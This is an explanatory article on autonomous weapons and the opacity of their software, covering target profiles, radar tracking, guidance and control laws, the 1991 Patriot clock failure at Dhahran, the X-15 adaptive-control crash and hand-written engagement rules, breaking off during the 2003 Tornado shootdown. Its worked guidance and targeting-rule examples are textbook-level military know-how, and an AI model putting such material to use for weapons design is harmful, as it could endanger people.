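# Autonomous weapons and the opacity of control algorithms and learned decision systems

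## Autonomous weapons, their software and what opacity means

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Militaries have used such weapons for decades, mostly against missiles, radars and warships. Their software consists of narrow parts: steering formulas, conditions written by programmers, image recognisers trained on data, and manoeuvring programs trained in a simulator. None of these parts is capable of general reasoning. Even so, the people who build and use a weapon often cannot predict what the whole system will do in unusual conditions, or explain afterwards why it did what it did. This problem is usually called opacity, the degree to which people cannot tell how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs.

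### Critical functions

The definition depends on two tasks, selecting a target and attacking it, which specialists call the weapon's critical functions. A person still switches the weapon on and may limit where and for how long it operates. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that sensor readings then trigger the strike when they match a "target profile", a general description such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know exactly which object the weapon will hit, or when. Autonomy in other tasks does not count, so the definition excludes a drone that only navigates by itself and a missile that locks on to a target a person has already picked.

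The oldest weapon that fits the definition is the landmine, which the ICRC describes as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. Weight on a pressure plate sets it off, and many mines contain no computer. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since about 1980, finds and shoots at incoming missiles faster than a crew could. Israel's Iron Dome, in service since 2011, detects incoming rockets by radar and, according to the encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026), uses features such as direction and speed to determine whether an object is a viable target. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until their sensors detect a matching target, also qualify.

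A weapon does not need general intelligence to be autonomous. A mine has no intelligence at all, yet it explodes without a person approving it. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of work by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes autonomy, which is a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals, from intelligence, which is its ability to determine the best way to achieve them.

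Some definitions are stricter. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and added that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that this definition, which the ministry has since softened, covers very few systems and differs from how others use the term. They also reject definitions that require a weapon to keep learning during use. Such a weapon almost certainly could not pass legally required testing, so the definition itself would settle whether autonomous weapons are legal.

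Lundgren and Wood call the definition by critical functions the "standard view" because the US Department of Defense, ICRC, campaign groups and many scholars share it. Government experts in Geneva agreed on a close variant for lethal weapons in 2026. The Brussels Times reported in *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) that 128 states also undertook that year to start drafting an international instrument. The weakness of the standard view is its breadth, since read literally it includes war dogs, as well as chatbots that pick out people online and send them propaganda. This breadth is useful for studying opacity because it puts weapons triggered by a pressure plate in the same category as weapons controlled by a neural network, though only the latter are hard to understand.

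### One engagement from sensor to steering

Consider a ship whose automatic gun guards against incoming missiles. The figures in this example are invented, but the methods are standard.

The engagement begins when the radar sends out pulses and measures the energy that comes back. The software keeps every echo stronger than a set threshold. Raising the threshold filters out more echoes from waves and birds, but it may also filter out the echo from a small missile.

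A single echo gives only one position, so a tracking program joins successive echoes into a path. Suppose the track puts an object 6,000 metres away and closing at 300 metres per second, and the radar measures every tenth of a second. The program predicts that the next echo will come from 5,970 metres, but the radar measures 5,960. Both numbers contain some error, so the program moves its prediction part of the way towards the measurement. With a weight of 0.4, the new estimate is 5,970 + 0.4 × (5,960 − 5,970) = 5,966 metres. The program corrects its estimate of the speed in a similar way, perhaps to 310 metres per second.

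The software then classifies the track by comparing it with a target profile, which covers speed, height, heading, and whether the object has answered a friend-or-foe radio query. On a weapon with a camera, an image recogniser may do this and return a score for each class of object.

The software then applies a rule for firing. The gun may fire if the object is classified as a missile, will pass within 200 metres of the ship and lies inside the permitted sector. Engineers call this step a decision as shorthand. Wood and Rebera (2026) point out in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that machines execute processes according to their programming and cannot properly be said to decide or choose.

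Last, a steering formula turns the difference between where the barrel points and where it should point into commands for the motors. In a guided missile, the same kind of formula controls the fins. The cycle repeats as new echoes arrive, until the object is gone or out of reach.

Each step passes a few numbers to the next and discards the rest. The firing rule's input may be only "missile, 310 metres per second, passing at 150 metres". Unless the designers also pass along some measure of doubt, that input doesn't include how faint the first echo was or how narrowly the object fell into its class. An investigator may find the record of the last step clear and still learn little from it if the mistake happened three steps earlier.

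### Four kinds of component

The steering step uses a control law, a formula that turns measured error into a steering or thrust command many times a second. The simplest is u = K × e, where e is the error, K is a fixed number called the gain and u is the command. With a gain of 2 per second, a pointing error of 3 degrees produces a turn of 6 degrees per second, and the turn slows as the error shrinks. An engineer chooses the equation and the gain, and can work out on paper how the gun or missile will respond, provided the real machine behaves like the model behind the equation.

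An engagement rule is a condition written by a person that decides how a detected object is classified or whether the weapon may attack it. Here is an example: "If the speed is above 250 metres per second, the height is falling and there is no friendly reply, mark the object as hostile." The US Patriot air-defence system relies on rules like this in its automatic mode. Anyone with access to the program can read the condition, but it can give the wrong result when circumstances combine in a way its writer never considered.

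To train a system to recognise tanks, engineers collect labelled images and choose a neural network, which is a long chain of multiplications and additions containing adjustable numbers called weights. They also choose a loss L, a quantity that is large when the network's answers are wrong. A short program called an optimiser then repeatedly updates each weight w by the step w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w measures how much the loss grows when that weight grows, and η sets the size of the step. The network's behaviour is therefore determined by the weights the optimiser sets, rather than by a description of a tank that someone has written down.

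A trained policy is a function, usually also a neural network, that maps observations to actions. Instead of labels, the designers write a reward, which might give points for getting behind an opposing aircraft and a heavy penalty for hitting the ground. The optimiser searches over many simulated fights for the weights that produce the highest expected total reward. Every action changes what the policy observes next, so the search can settle on manoeuvres that none of the designers had thought of.

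A single weapon can contain all four components. Militaries also use general language models, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) examines them as aids to military decisions. No step of the engagement above depends on such a model.

### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a UNIDIR study of military AI, starts from two demands: a system should do what people expect, and it should do so for intelligible reasons. The first concerns predictability, how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. The second concerns understandability, how well people can say why a system did what it did. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), unpredictable behaviour makes a system harder to verify, since engineers cannot test every condition, while missing explanations make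 failures harder to diagnose and may leave commanders unwilling to rely on the system.

A system can be predictable without being understandable. Suppose a recogniser sorts patrol boats from fishing boats at one harbour entrance, always through the same camera and under the same lamps, and correctly classifies 9,990 of 10,000 test images from that spot. The operator can rely on it there tomorrow night, even though no one may be able to say whether the network's output depends on the hull, the gun mount or the wake.

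The reverse also occurs. Suppose an engagement rule permits fire at anything faster than 250 metres per second, the software checks the speed once, and an object arrives at exactly that speed. The radar's measurements can be off by a few metres per second in either direction. The system fires if the reading is 251 and holds if it is 249. The two outcomes are about equally likely, so no one can predict which will happen, but the complete reason is in the log afterwards.

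Predicting how a weapon will respond is also different from predicting its effect. Even when an engineer knows what load will set off a mine, nobody can say who will step on it. The ICRC therefore ties the danger to civilians to both the weapon's reliability in the circumstances of use and the predictability of its effects, and expects the danger to grow as the surroundings become more complex. Spazian and colleagues likewise treat predictability and understandability as changing with the operator's knowledge and the environment, rather than as fixed properties that could be measured once in a laboratory.

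*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) claims that opacity entrenches unpredictability, because no one can have complete confidence in a system whose workings they cannot follow. The harbour example suggests a narrower claim, that a long test record justifies confidence, but only in conditions like those of the test. If a patrol boat is at anchor and leaves no wake, the record is of little help, and only someone who knew what the network responds to could predict what the system will do.

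### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine 'thinks'*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in civilian systems such as spam filters and credit scoring: deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many variables and the way people reason. All three also apply to weapons. Secrecy is stronger there than in banking, since an enemy who knew the thresholds in an engagement rule could fly just below them. Operators are usually technically illiterate in this sense, because they have learned to run a weapon but not to read its code.

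One part of the mismatch is size. Reading ten million weights at one per second would take about 116 days without a break. Wood and Rebera add that developers may retrain a model within weeks or months, so a full review can be out of date before it ends. A very large handwritten program can also be too long for people to review, although Wood and Rebera regard rule-based systems as generally transparent.

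Learned systems are also opaque because no person wrote the program. A programmer who sets a threshold at 250 metres per second can explain why, but nobody chose the individual weights in a network, which result from many small corrections during training. Wood and Rebera argue that people may not even know which elements of the finished program come directly from human inputs, which follow logically from those inputs, and which the training process drew from the data. They call such systems opaque in principle as well as in practice.

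Calling a learned system opaque in principle may be too strong. An engineer who has the file of weights and the recorded input can replay every multiplication, but has no translation of those multiplications into terms such as "hull" or "wake". Whether researchers can supply one is an open question. In practice, this opacity still differs from secrecy and technical illiteracy, because neither disclosing the system nor teaching people to read code would explain what the weights mean.

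It also matters to whom a system is opaque. A secret engagement rule is opaque to the operator but not to its designer, while a large trained network is opaque to both. The designer may also know nothing about the place where the weapon is eventually used. Wood and Rebera describe an object-identification system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the footage before anyone acts, the guard sees that there is no weapon and the error does no harm. In an autonomous weapon, the same error can lead directly to an attack. The operator cannot easily prevent this by restricting where or when the weapon runs, because nobody has been able to say which mistakes to expect.

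### Operating envelope and distribution shift

Every weapon has an operating envelope, the range of conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. For the ship's gun, this might include a band of target speeds, a maximum range and a maximum wave height. Older autonomous weapons tend to stay within their envelopes. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, observes that these weapons stand in a fixed position, close to their users, and look for simple targets. The operator knows roughly where force will fall, notices when the surroundings change, and can switch the weapon off. A munition that roams over a town for an hour lacks most of these advantages, even if its software is no more complicated.

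Trained components have a second boundary, which is harder to see. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose that 95 per cent of a recogniser's images show vehicles in summer and 5 per cent show them in snow, and that the network errs on 2 per cent of the summer images and 40 per cent of the snowy ones. Its overall error rate is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 3.9 per cent, which looks acceptable. If the weapon is then sent to a winter front where 90 per cent of scenes contain snow, the error rate rises to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 40 = 36.2 per cent, even though the network's weights are unchanged.

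A weapon's specified operating conditions may not match the conditions covered by its training data. A specification for use "in daylight, at up to two kilometres" includes a snowfield at noon, even if the training images contained no snow. An operator can therefore follow the manual exactly and still, without any warning, use the weapon in conditions its training data did not cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists misclassification under unfamiliar conditions among the dangers of newer AI-based weapons. An enemy can create such conditions deliberately by jamming a sensor, feeding it false signals or disguising a vehicle, which is why the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime.

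## Guidance and control algorithms

The gun in the example above uses the simplest control law, u = K × e. Missiles and aircraft use more elaborate laws of the same kind. These laws are easy to read, but they can still fail in unforeseen ways because each formula rests on assumptions about the machine and its surroundings that do not appear in the formula.

### From measured error to command

Feedback control repeatedly measures the error left by the last command and uses it to compute the next one. The most common formula is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control:

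u = Kp × e + Ki × ∫e dt + Kd × de/dt

Here e is the present error, ∫e dt is the error added up over time, and de/dt is the rate at which the error changes. An engineer sets the three gains Kp, Ki and Kd.

Suppose the ship's gun uses only the proportional term, with a gain of 2 per second, and tracks a target crossing the sky at 4 degrees per second. The barrel turns at 4 degrees per second only when the error is 2 degrees, so it stays 2 degrees behind the target. At a range of 2,000 metres, that is a miss of about 70 metres. The integral term removes this lag. It grows while any error remains, until it supplies the whole 4 degrees per second and the error is zero. The derivative term slows the barrel as the error shrinks, so it does not swing past the target.

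Raising the gain, K, corrects errors faster, but only up to a point. Suppose the gun uses only the proportional term against a stationary target, and the computer updates the command every tenth of a second. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.1 × K. With K = 2, an error of 3 degrees shrinks to 2.4, then to 1.92. With K = 20, the factor is −1, so the barrel keeps swinging between 3 degrees on one side of the target and 3 degrees on the other. With K = 25, each swing is one and a half times as large as the last. The critical gain, here 20, is the gain at which the swings neither grow nor shrink.

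Motors and fins also have limits. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky express such a limit as a saturation function, in which the output equals the command up to a maximum and stays at the maximum for any larger command. If the gun's motor cannot exceed 30 degrees per second, commands of 31 and 300 have the same effect. The integral term can keep growing while the motor runs at its limit, and then drive the barrel past the target. Engineers call this wind-up, and usually prevent it by freezing the integral whenever the motor reaches its limit.

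### Proportional navigation

Sailors know that two ships will collide if each sees the other at a constant bearing while the distance shrinks. A homing missile makes use of the same fact. It will hit if the line of sight, the straight line from missile to target, stops rotating while the range closes. Proportional navigation turns the missile so as to cancel the rotation:

a = N × Vc × (line-of-sight rate)

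The result, a, is the sideways acceleration the missile should produce. Vc is the closing speed, the line-of-sight rate is in radians per second, and N is a constant the designer chooses. *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) derives the law and shows that N must be greater than 2 for stable guidance. It attributes the law's long use to its simplicity, since the basic version needs little information about how the target is moving.

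With N = 4 and a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second, a line-of-sight rate of 0.01 radians per second gives a commanded acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, or about 4 g. A rate of 0.1 gives 400, or about 41 g. If the airframe can withstand only 30 g, the flight computer has to cap the command at that level. Above about 0.074 radians per second, the formula still gives an exact value, but the missile turns equally hard whatever rate the seeker measures. Palumbo and colleagues describe the guidance loop as "essentially opened" in this state, and warn that a large miss can follow if it persists close to the target.

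The law tends to command large accelerations late in the flight. Palumbo, Harrison and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Filter Fundamentals*, write it for N = 3 in an equivalent form based on position, speed and time. For any N, the commanded acceleration is a = N × m / t², where t is the time left before impact and m is the distance by which the missile would miss if neither it nor the target turned again. With N = 4, a predicted miss of 10 metres requires about 4 g one second before impact and about 41 g at 0.316 seconds.

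When two aircraft fly close together, a missile's aiming error may appear only moments before impact. Until then, its radar beam is usually too wide to separate them, so the missile may steer for a point between them. Suppose the aircraft are 20 metres apart and the seeker separates them 0.316 seconds before impact, when the missile is heading for the midpoint, 10 metres from each. A 30 g turn can move the missile ½ × 294 × 0.316² ≈ 15 metres in that time, so it can still hit if it responds at once. The derivation by Palumbo and colleagues assumes this instant and perfect response. If a real missile takes a tenth of a second to begin its turn, it can correct only about 7 metres and misses by about 3. If the aircraft are 50 metres apart, even a missile that responds instantly misses by about 10 metres.

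The missile's nose cover causes a subtler problem. It bends incoming radar waves by an angle that varies with the direction in which the seeker looks, so a swing of the missile's body registers as a rotation of the line of sight. Palumbo and colleagues show that this changes N to an effective value of N / (1 + r × N × Vc/vM), where vM is the missile's speed and r measures how quickly the bending varies with look direction. With N = 3 and r = 0.06, guidance is stable against a target approaching at half the missile's speed, where the effective value is 2.36, but the value falls to 1.95, below the limit of 2, if the target approaches at twice the missile's speed. Engineers cannot fully correct for r in advance because the bending depends on factors including the cover's temperature and thickness.

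Proportional navigation worked well through the 1960s and early 1970s, but by the mid-1970s designers expected it to fail against highly manoeuvrable aircraft and faster missiles. *Modern Homing Missile Guidance Theory and Techniques* (Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd, 2010) recounts that designers turned to optimal control, a branch of mathematics that derives the best command from an explicit model of the engagement. Guidance laws derived this way can perform better, but they depend more on the model being right.

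### Kalman filters and range gates

A guidance law needs to know where the target is and how it is moving, but sensors supply only noisy measurements. The usual remedy is a Kalman filter. Like the ship's tracking program, it predicts, compares and corrects, but instead of using a fixed weight of 0.4 it calculates the weight afresh each time:

W = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction, meaning the square of its typical error, and R is the variance of the measurement. Suppose the predicted range of 5,970 metres has a typical error of 8 metres and the radar measurement has a typical error of 10. Then W = 64 / (64 + 100) = 0.39. The measurement of 5,960 metres moves the estimate to about 5,966, and the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − 0.39) × 64 ≈ 39. Before the next prediction, the filter adds an allowance Q for motion that the model leaves out. With Q = 25, P returns to 64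 for the next cycle.

The calculation assumes that measurement errors are random, average out to zero and have the size the engineer entered as R. In unusual conditions, all three assumptions may fail. Palumbo and colleagues note that radar reflections can flicker severely as a target moves, and that at low altitude the sea and ground scatter unwanted echoes into the receiver. If reflections from the waves make every reading too high, averaging more readings will not remove the error.

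The filter also assumes that the target moves roughly as the model predicts. Suppose an engineer sets Q to zero because the expected targets fly straight. After 100 echoes, the weight on the newest one is about 1 per cent, and the calculated error of the estimate is about 1 metre. If the target then turns, each new echo corrects only a hundredth of the discrepancy. The true error grows, but the calculated error stays near 1 metre because the standard formula for P does not use the measurements. An operator who sees only the calculated error has no reason to doubt the track.

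Many trackers also use a range gate, a window around the predicted position, and ignore echoes outside it. In the example, the typical difference between prediction and measurement is √(64 + 100) ≈ 12.8 metres, so a designer might set the gate at three times that, or about 38 metres either way. This gate would accept an echo at 5,960 metres but reject one at 5,900. The gate keeps birds, waves and other aircraft from corrupting the track. But if the prediction is wrong by more than 38 metres, the gate discards the target's true echo, which the tracker needs to correct the prediction.

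### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base but did not fire. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office, which audits government programmes for the US Congress, traced the failure to a range gate in the wrong place.

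When a Patriot radar detected an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate the area, called the range gate, where it should appear next. If the radar found the object inside the gate, the system confirmed it as a Scud. Calculating the gate required accurate times. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds.

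In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011001100...), just as one third is in decimal. The Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, stored numbers in 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, July 1992) gives the mathematics of the error. Keeping 23 binary places makes the stored value too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock therefore lost 0.1 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0000000954 seconds.

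By the time of the attack, the battery had run for more than 100 hours without a restart. A hundred hours is 3,600,000 ticks, so the clock error was 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds, which agrees with GAO's figure. The computed time was 359,999.6567 seconds instead of 360,000. (GAO's table prints 355,999.6667, evidently a misprint.) The table below lists the shifts of the gate that GAO gives. The last column expresses each shift as a share of the gate, on the scale the Army used.

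| Hours of running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

According to Patriot officials, the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent, so the battery had been unable to track Scuds since about its twentieth hour of operation. GAO's figure of 687 metres for the shift implies a Scud speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere GAO gives the speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,676 metres per second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Either shift is several times larger than the system could tolerate.

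Skeel pointed out that a slow clock does not fully explain the failure. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times come from the same slow clock, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For two pulses one second apart, the remaining error is a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels about 2 millimetres. According to Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot cope with fast missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed it. The computer could then subtract an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

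The arithmetic supports this account. Suppose the first pulse arrives at 360,000 seconds and the second at 360,001. If the program uses the old conversion for both times, the interval is 1.0000 seconds to four decimal places. If it uses the old conversion for the first and the new one for the second, the interval is 360,001 − 359,999.6567 = 1.3433 seconds, and the gate lies a third of a second too far along the Scud's path. Skeel credits the explanation only to "further inquiries", and GAO does not mention the routine. But the shifts GAO reports grow with total running time, which would not happen if the errors cancelled. It follows that the old, less accurate program would have placed the gate correctly, and that improving only part of it caused the failure.

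The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stood in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. According to GAO, the Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack, when Israeli crews reported that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after 8 hours. Officials thought the Israeli case was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long was too long. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero.

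The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. According to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), the cassettes carrying it had reached Riyadh on 24 February but did not have the highest delivery priority. The operators were expecting the Scud because another unit had tracked it passing overhead, but nothing appeared on their screens. A correct gate would have allowed the battery to fire, though it might not have saved the barracks, since Saǧlam also cites an official finding that only about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war left strong evidence of a destroyed warhead.

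### Gain scheduling and adaptive control

A single gain may not suit a fast aircraft or missile throughout a flight, because conditions vary so much. Fins work by pushing against the air, so the same deflection turns the craft far less in the thin air at high altitude than near the ground. A gain set for low altitude is therefore too weak higher up, and one set for high altitude can exceed the critical gain lower down.

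Gain scheduling handles this with a table. Engineers calculate suitable gains for a set of speeds and altitudes, and in flight the computer looks up the gains or interpolates between them. If the fins are ten times as effective in one condition as in another, the table might give a tenth of the gain. Engineers can read and check the table line by line, but the method requires reliable measurements of the surrounding air and good prior knowledge of the aircraft's behavior in every condition listed. Abrupt switching between controllers can also cause problems.

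Adaptive control adjusts the gain from the aircraft's own response instead of a table of air conditions. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes an early example on the third X-15. The X-15s were three American rocket planes that were released from a bomber at about 14 kilometres and could climb to the edge of space. The control system raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held it there. A filter isolated vibrations near the expected frequency, and a circuit lowered the gain when they were stronger than a fixed reference and raised it when they were weaker. This kept the aircraft's response nearly constant.

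The system flew 65 times and had only two lasting failures that affected its performance. Pilots rated the aircraft better than the other two X-15s outside the atmosphere and on re-entry. But the method worked properly only if the vibrations it detected came from the control loop. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements could contain the same frequencies and lower the gain when it should have stayed high. A large, slow command could swamp the circuit and hide the vibrations, so that the gain rose past its critical value. On two earlier flights, a demand for pitch had used up the movement of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll, and the aircraft briefly could not be controlled in roll.

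On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the aircraft up for a flight to about 76 kilometres. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of an experimental probe in a wingtip pod began to produce electrical arcs, which disturbed the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes. Managers had not required environmental tests of the probe because they did not consider it critical to flight.

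The electrical noise repeatedly drove the gains down. Near the ground this would have mattered little, because the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain. But Thompson and Welsh explain in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* that the designers also used the gain to control when the small rockets that steer the craft where the air is too thin for fins switched on. A high gain normally meant thin air, so the rockets came on when the average gain passed 90 per cent of its maximum and went off when it fell below 60 per cent. Because the noise lowered the gain even in thin air, the automatic rockets were off for most of the time outside the atmosphere, and no instrument showed Adams that they were off.

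Adams switched to manual rocket control, apparently misread a display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft away from its direction of flight. At about 73 kilometres it was sideways to its path and entered a spin. By the time it came out of the spin, in a dive at about 37 kilometres, the large commands and rapid rotation had driven all the gains to their maximum, which was far too high for the thickening air. The tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their maximum speed, 26 degrees per second. This used up all their movement, so Adams had no effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke up about 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

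Investigators have weighted the causes differently. Thompson and Welsh concluded that the system "functioned as designed" but that the design did not account for this combination of conditions and pilot response. They did not blame the adaptive method alone, since separate surfaces for pitch and roll, or faster actuators, would have prevented the final oscillation. Barshi and colleagues emphasized people and procedures more. Ground controllers had clear signs of malfunction but kept telling Adams that the flight looked good, and the aircraft could very likely have been recovered if they had aborted the mission. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the adaptive system when he took manual control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise attributes the loss to a combination of electrical, flight-control and instrument failures.

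Dydek and colleagues reconstructed the crash differently, simulating the aircraft with its original controller and cutting the effectiveness of one tail surface by 80 per cent. The simulated X-15 drifted off its heading, dived and oscillated much as the real one had, but unlike the real one it did not recover from the spin. A modern adaptive controller completed the manoeuvre under the same fault, and they concluded that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. That conclusion goes beyond their simulation, which shows that a damaged tail surface could have led to a similar crash. Thompson and Welsh instead trace the trouble to noise in the gain circuit and to the rockets being off. A better controller also would not have corrected a pilot's reading of a misleading display.

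### Where the equations stop helping

An engineer can check every formula in this section with a pocket calculator, but it is much harder to predict their combined effect once some part of the weapon reaches a limit. Within the limits, many control systems are roughly linear, so twice the command produces twice the response, and engineers can learn a great deal from a few tests. This proportionality failed in NASA's simulator runs of the X-15. The aircraft followed the intended response closely after a small roll command, but after a large one the tail surfaces reached the maximum speed at which they could move, and the aircraft departed from the intended response and also slid sideways.

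The equations for a missile under proportional navigation are so nonlinear that, according to Palumbo and colleagues, attempts to solve them on paper have had limited success, even when analysts consider only the geometry of motion. Engineers therefore rely on simulation, where each run covers only the target, noise and delays that someone chose to include. The Patriot's clock error was far simpler, and one multiplication would have revealed it for a given running time. But according to GAO, Army officials never used the Israeli data to work out how many hours a battery could run before it stopped tracking.

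## Engagement rules and decision trees written by hand

A correct track gives an object's position and motion but not its identity, so an air-defence system applies engagement rules to classify the object. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, lists the Patriot, the US Navy's Aegis system and Harpy-type loitering munitions among weapons that have had autonomous functions for decades. People can read these rules, yet in 2003 the Patriot's software twice classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, and three airmen died.

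### From measurements to a permitted action

Most rules compare a measurement, such as speed or altitude, with a threshold. A long-range ballistic missile climbs far higher than any aircraft and falls at several times the speed of sound, so thresholds on altitude and speed separate the two well. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, is harder to classify because it can fly at altitudes and speeds that aircraft also use.

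The system also sends a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF). A transponder on a friendly aircraft answers automatically with the right code. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because the transponder may have failed, the missile battery may lack the current code, or a hill may block the signal. A rule with only two branches, "reply" and "no reply", treats a friendly aircraft in any of these cases the same as an enemy missile.

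Radar-seeking loitering munitions classify targets by their radar emissions. In the textbook version, a receiver measures a radar signal's frequency, the length of its pulses and the interval between them, and the software compares these values with a stored library. If a library entry covers frequencies from 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz and intervals from 1.0 to 1.2 milliseconds, an enemy radar at 3.0 gigahertz that pulses every 1.1 milliseconds fits it, but so does a harbour radar with the same settings. The measurements also don't show who is near the antenna. The software cannot match a radar that is switched off.

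The last step links each class to a permitted action, such as holding fire, asking headquarters or launching. This link is partly in the software and partly in the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when soldiers may use force. The operator's role also depends on the operating mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes two modes on the Patriot. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only after an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

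### A friendly aircraft in a small decision tree

A decision tree arranges conditions so that the answer to each one determines what the program checks next. Here is an invented tree for a battery that must protect itself against anti-radiation missiles:

1. Does the object send a valid IFF reply? If yes: friendly, hold fire. If no, go to 2.
2. Is it faster than 200 metres per second? If no: slow aircraft, keep tracking. If yes, go to 3.
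3. Is it heading within 10 degrees of the battery? If no: passing aircraft, keep tracking. If yes, go to 4.
4. Is it losing height at more than 20 metres per second? If no: approaching aircraft, ask headquarters. If yes: anti-radiation missile, may fire in self-defence.

Suppose a friendly jet is flying home at 230 metres per second to an airfield just behind the battery, and its transponder has failed without the pilot noticing. The jet sends no reply, it is fast enough to pass step 2, and its heading is only 4 degrees off the battery. While it flies level, the tree classifies it as an approaching aircraft. When the pilot begins to descend at 25 metres per second, the label changes to anti-radiation missile. If the pilot turns 15 degrees away from the battery twenty seconds later to line up with the runway, the label changes to passing aircraft, but the battery may already have fired.

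Every measurement in this example is correct, and the program follows the tree exactly. The error is in the tree's rule that an object is a missile if all four statements about it are true. The tree's author could protect the jet by raising the speed threshold to 400 metres per second, but the battery would then classify any slower anti-radiation missile as an aircraft. Broader criteria catch more types of missile but also more friendly aircraft. Narrowing them is safe only if the author knows which missiles the enemy has.

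### How conditions multiply

Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, although the tree has only five outcomes. Eight of these combinations end at "friendly" because the tree stops at step 1 after a valid reply. One of the eight covers an object that dives at the battery at high speed while transmitting a copied code. The author could write the whole tree without thinking of that case.

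Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 and twenty give 1,048,576. A reviewer who spent one minute on each combination of twenty conditions would need about two years without a break. If each condition can also be "unknown", because a sensor has failed or has not had time to measure, twenty conditions give 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

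Most of these combinations will never occur, but the dangerous ones can be more common than a designer expects. Suppose one friendly flight in 100 has a silent transponder, one in 50 heads straight for a battery, and one in 20 descends steeply while in range. If these events are independent, all three coincide in one flight in 100,000. But if the battery is beside an airfield, nearly every aircraft that heads for it is also coming down to land. All three then coincide in about one flight in 5,000, twenty times as often. Someone reading the rules could not discover this, because it depends on where the army has put the battery.

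### The RAF Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, at the start of the Iraq War, a US Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado over Kuwait and killed its pilot and navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF Board of Inquiry that investigated the loss.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base from a mission over Iraq. It followed the published speeds and heights and had just begun its descent when the missile hit it at 17,938 feet (about 5,470 metres). The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement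 allowed.

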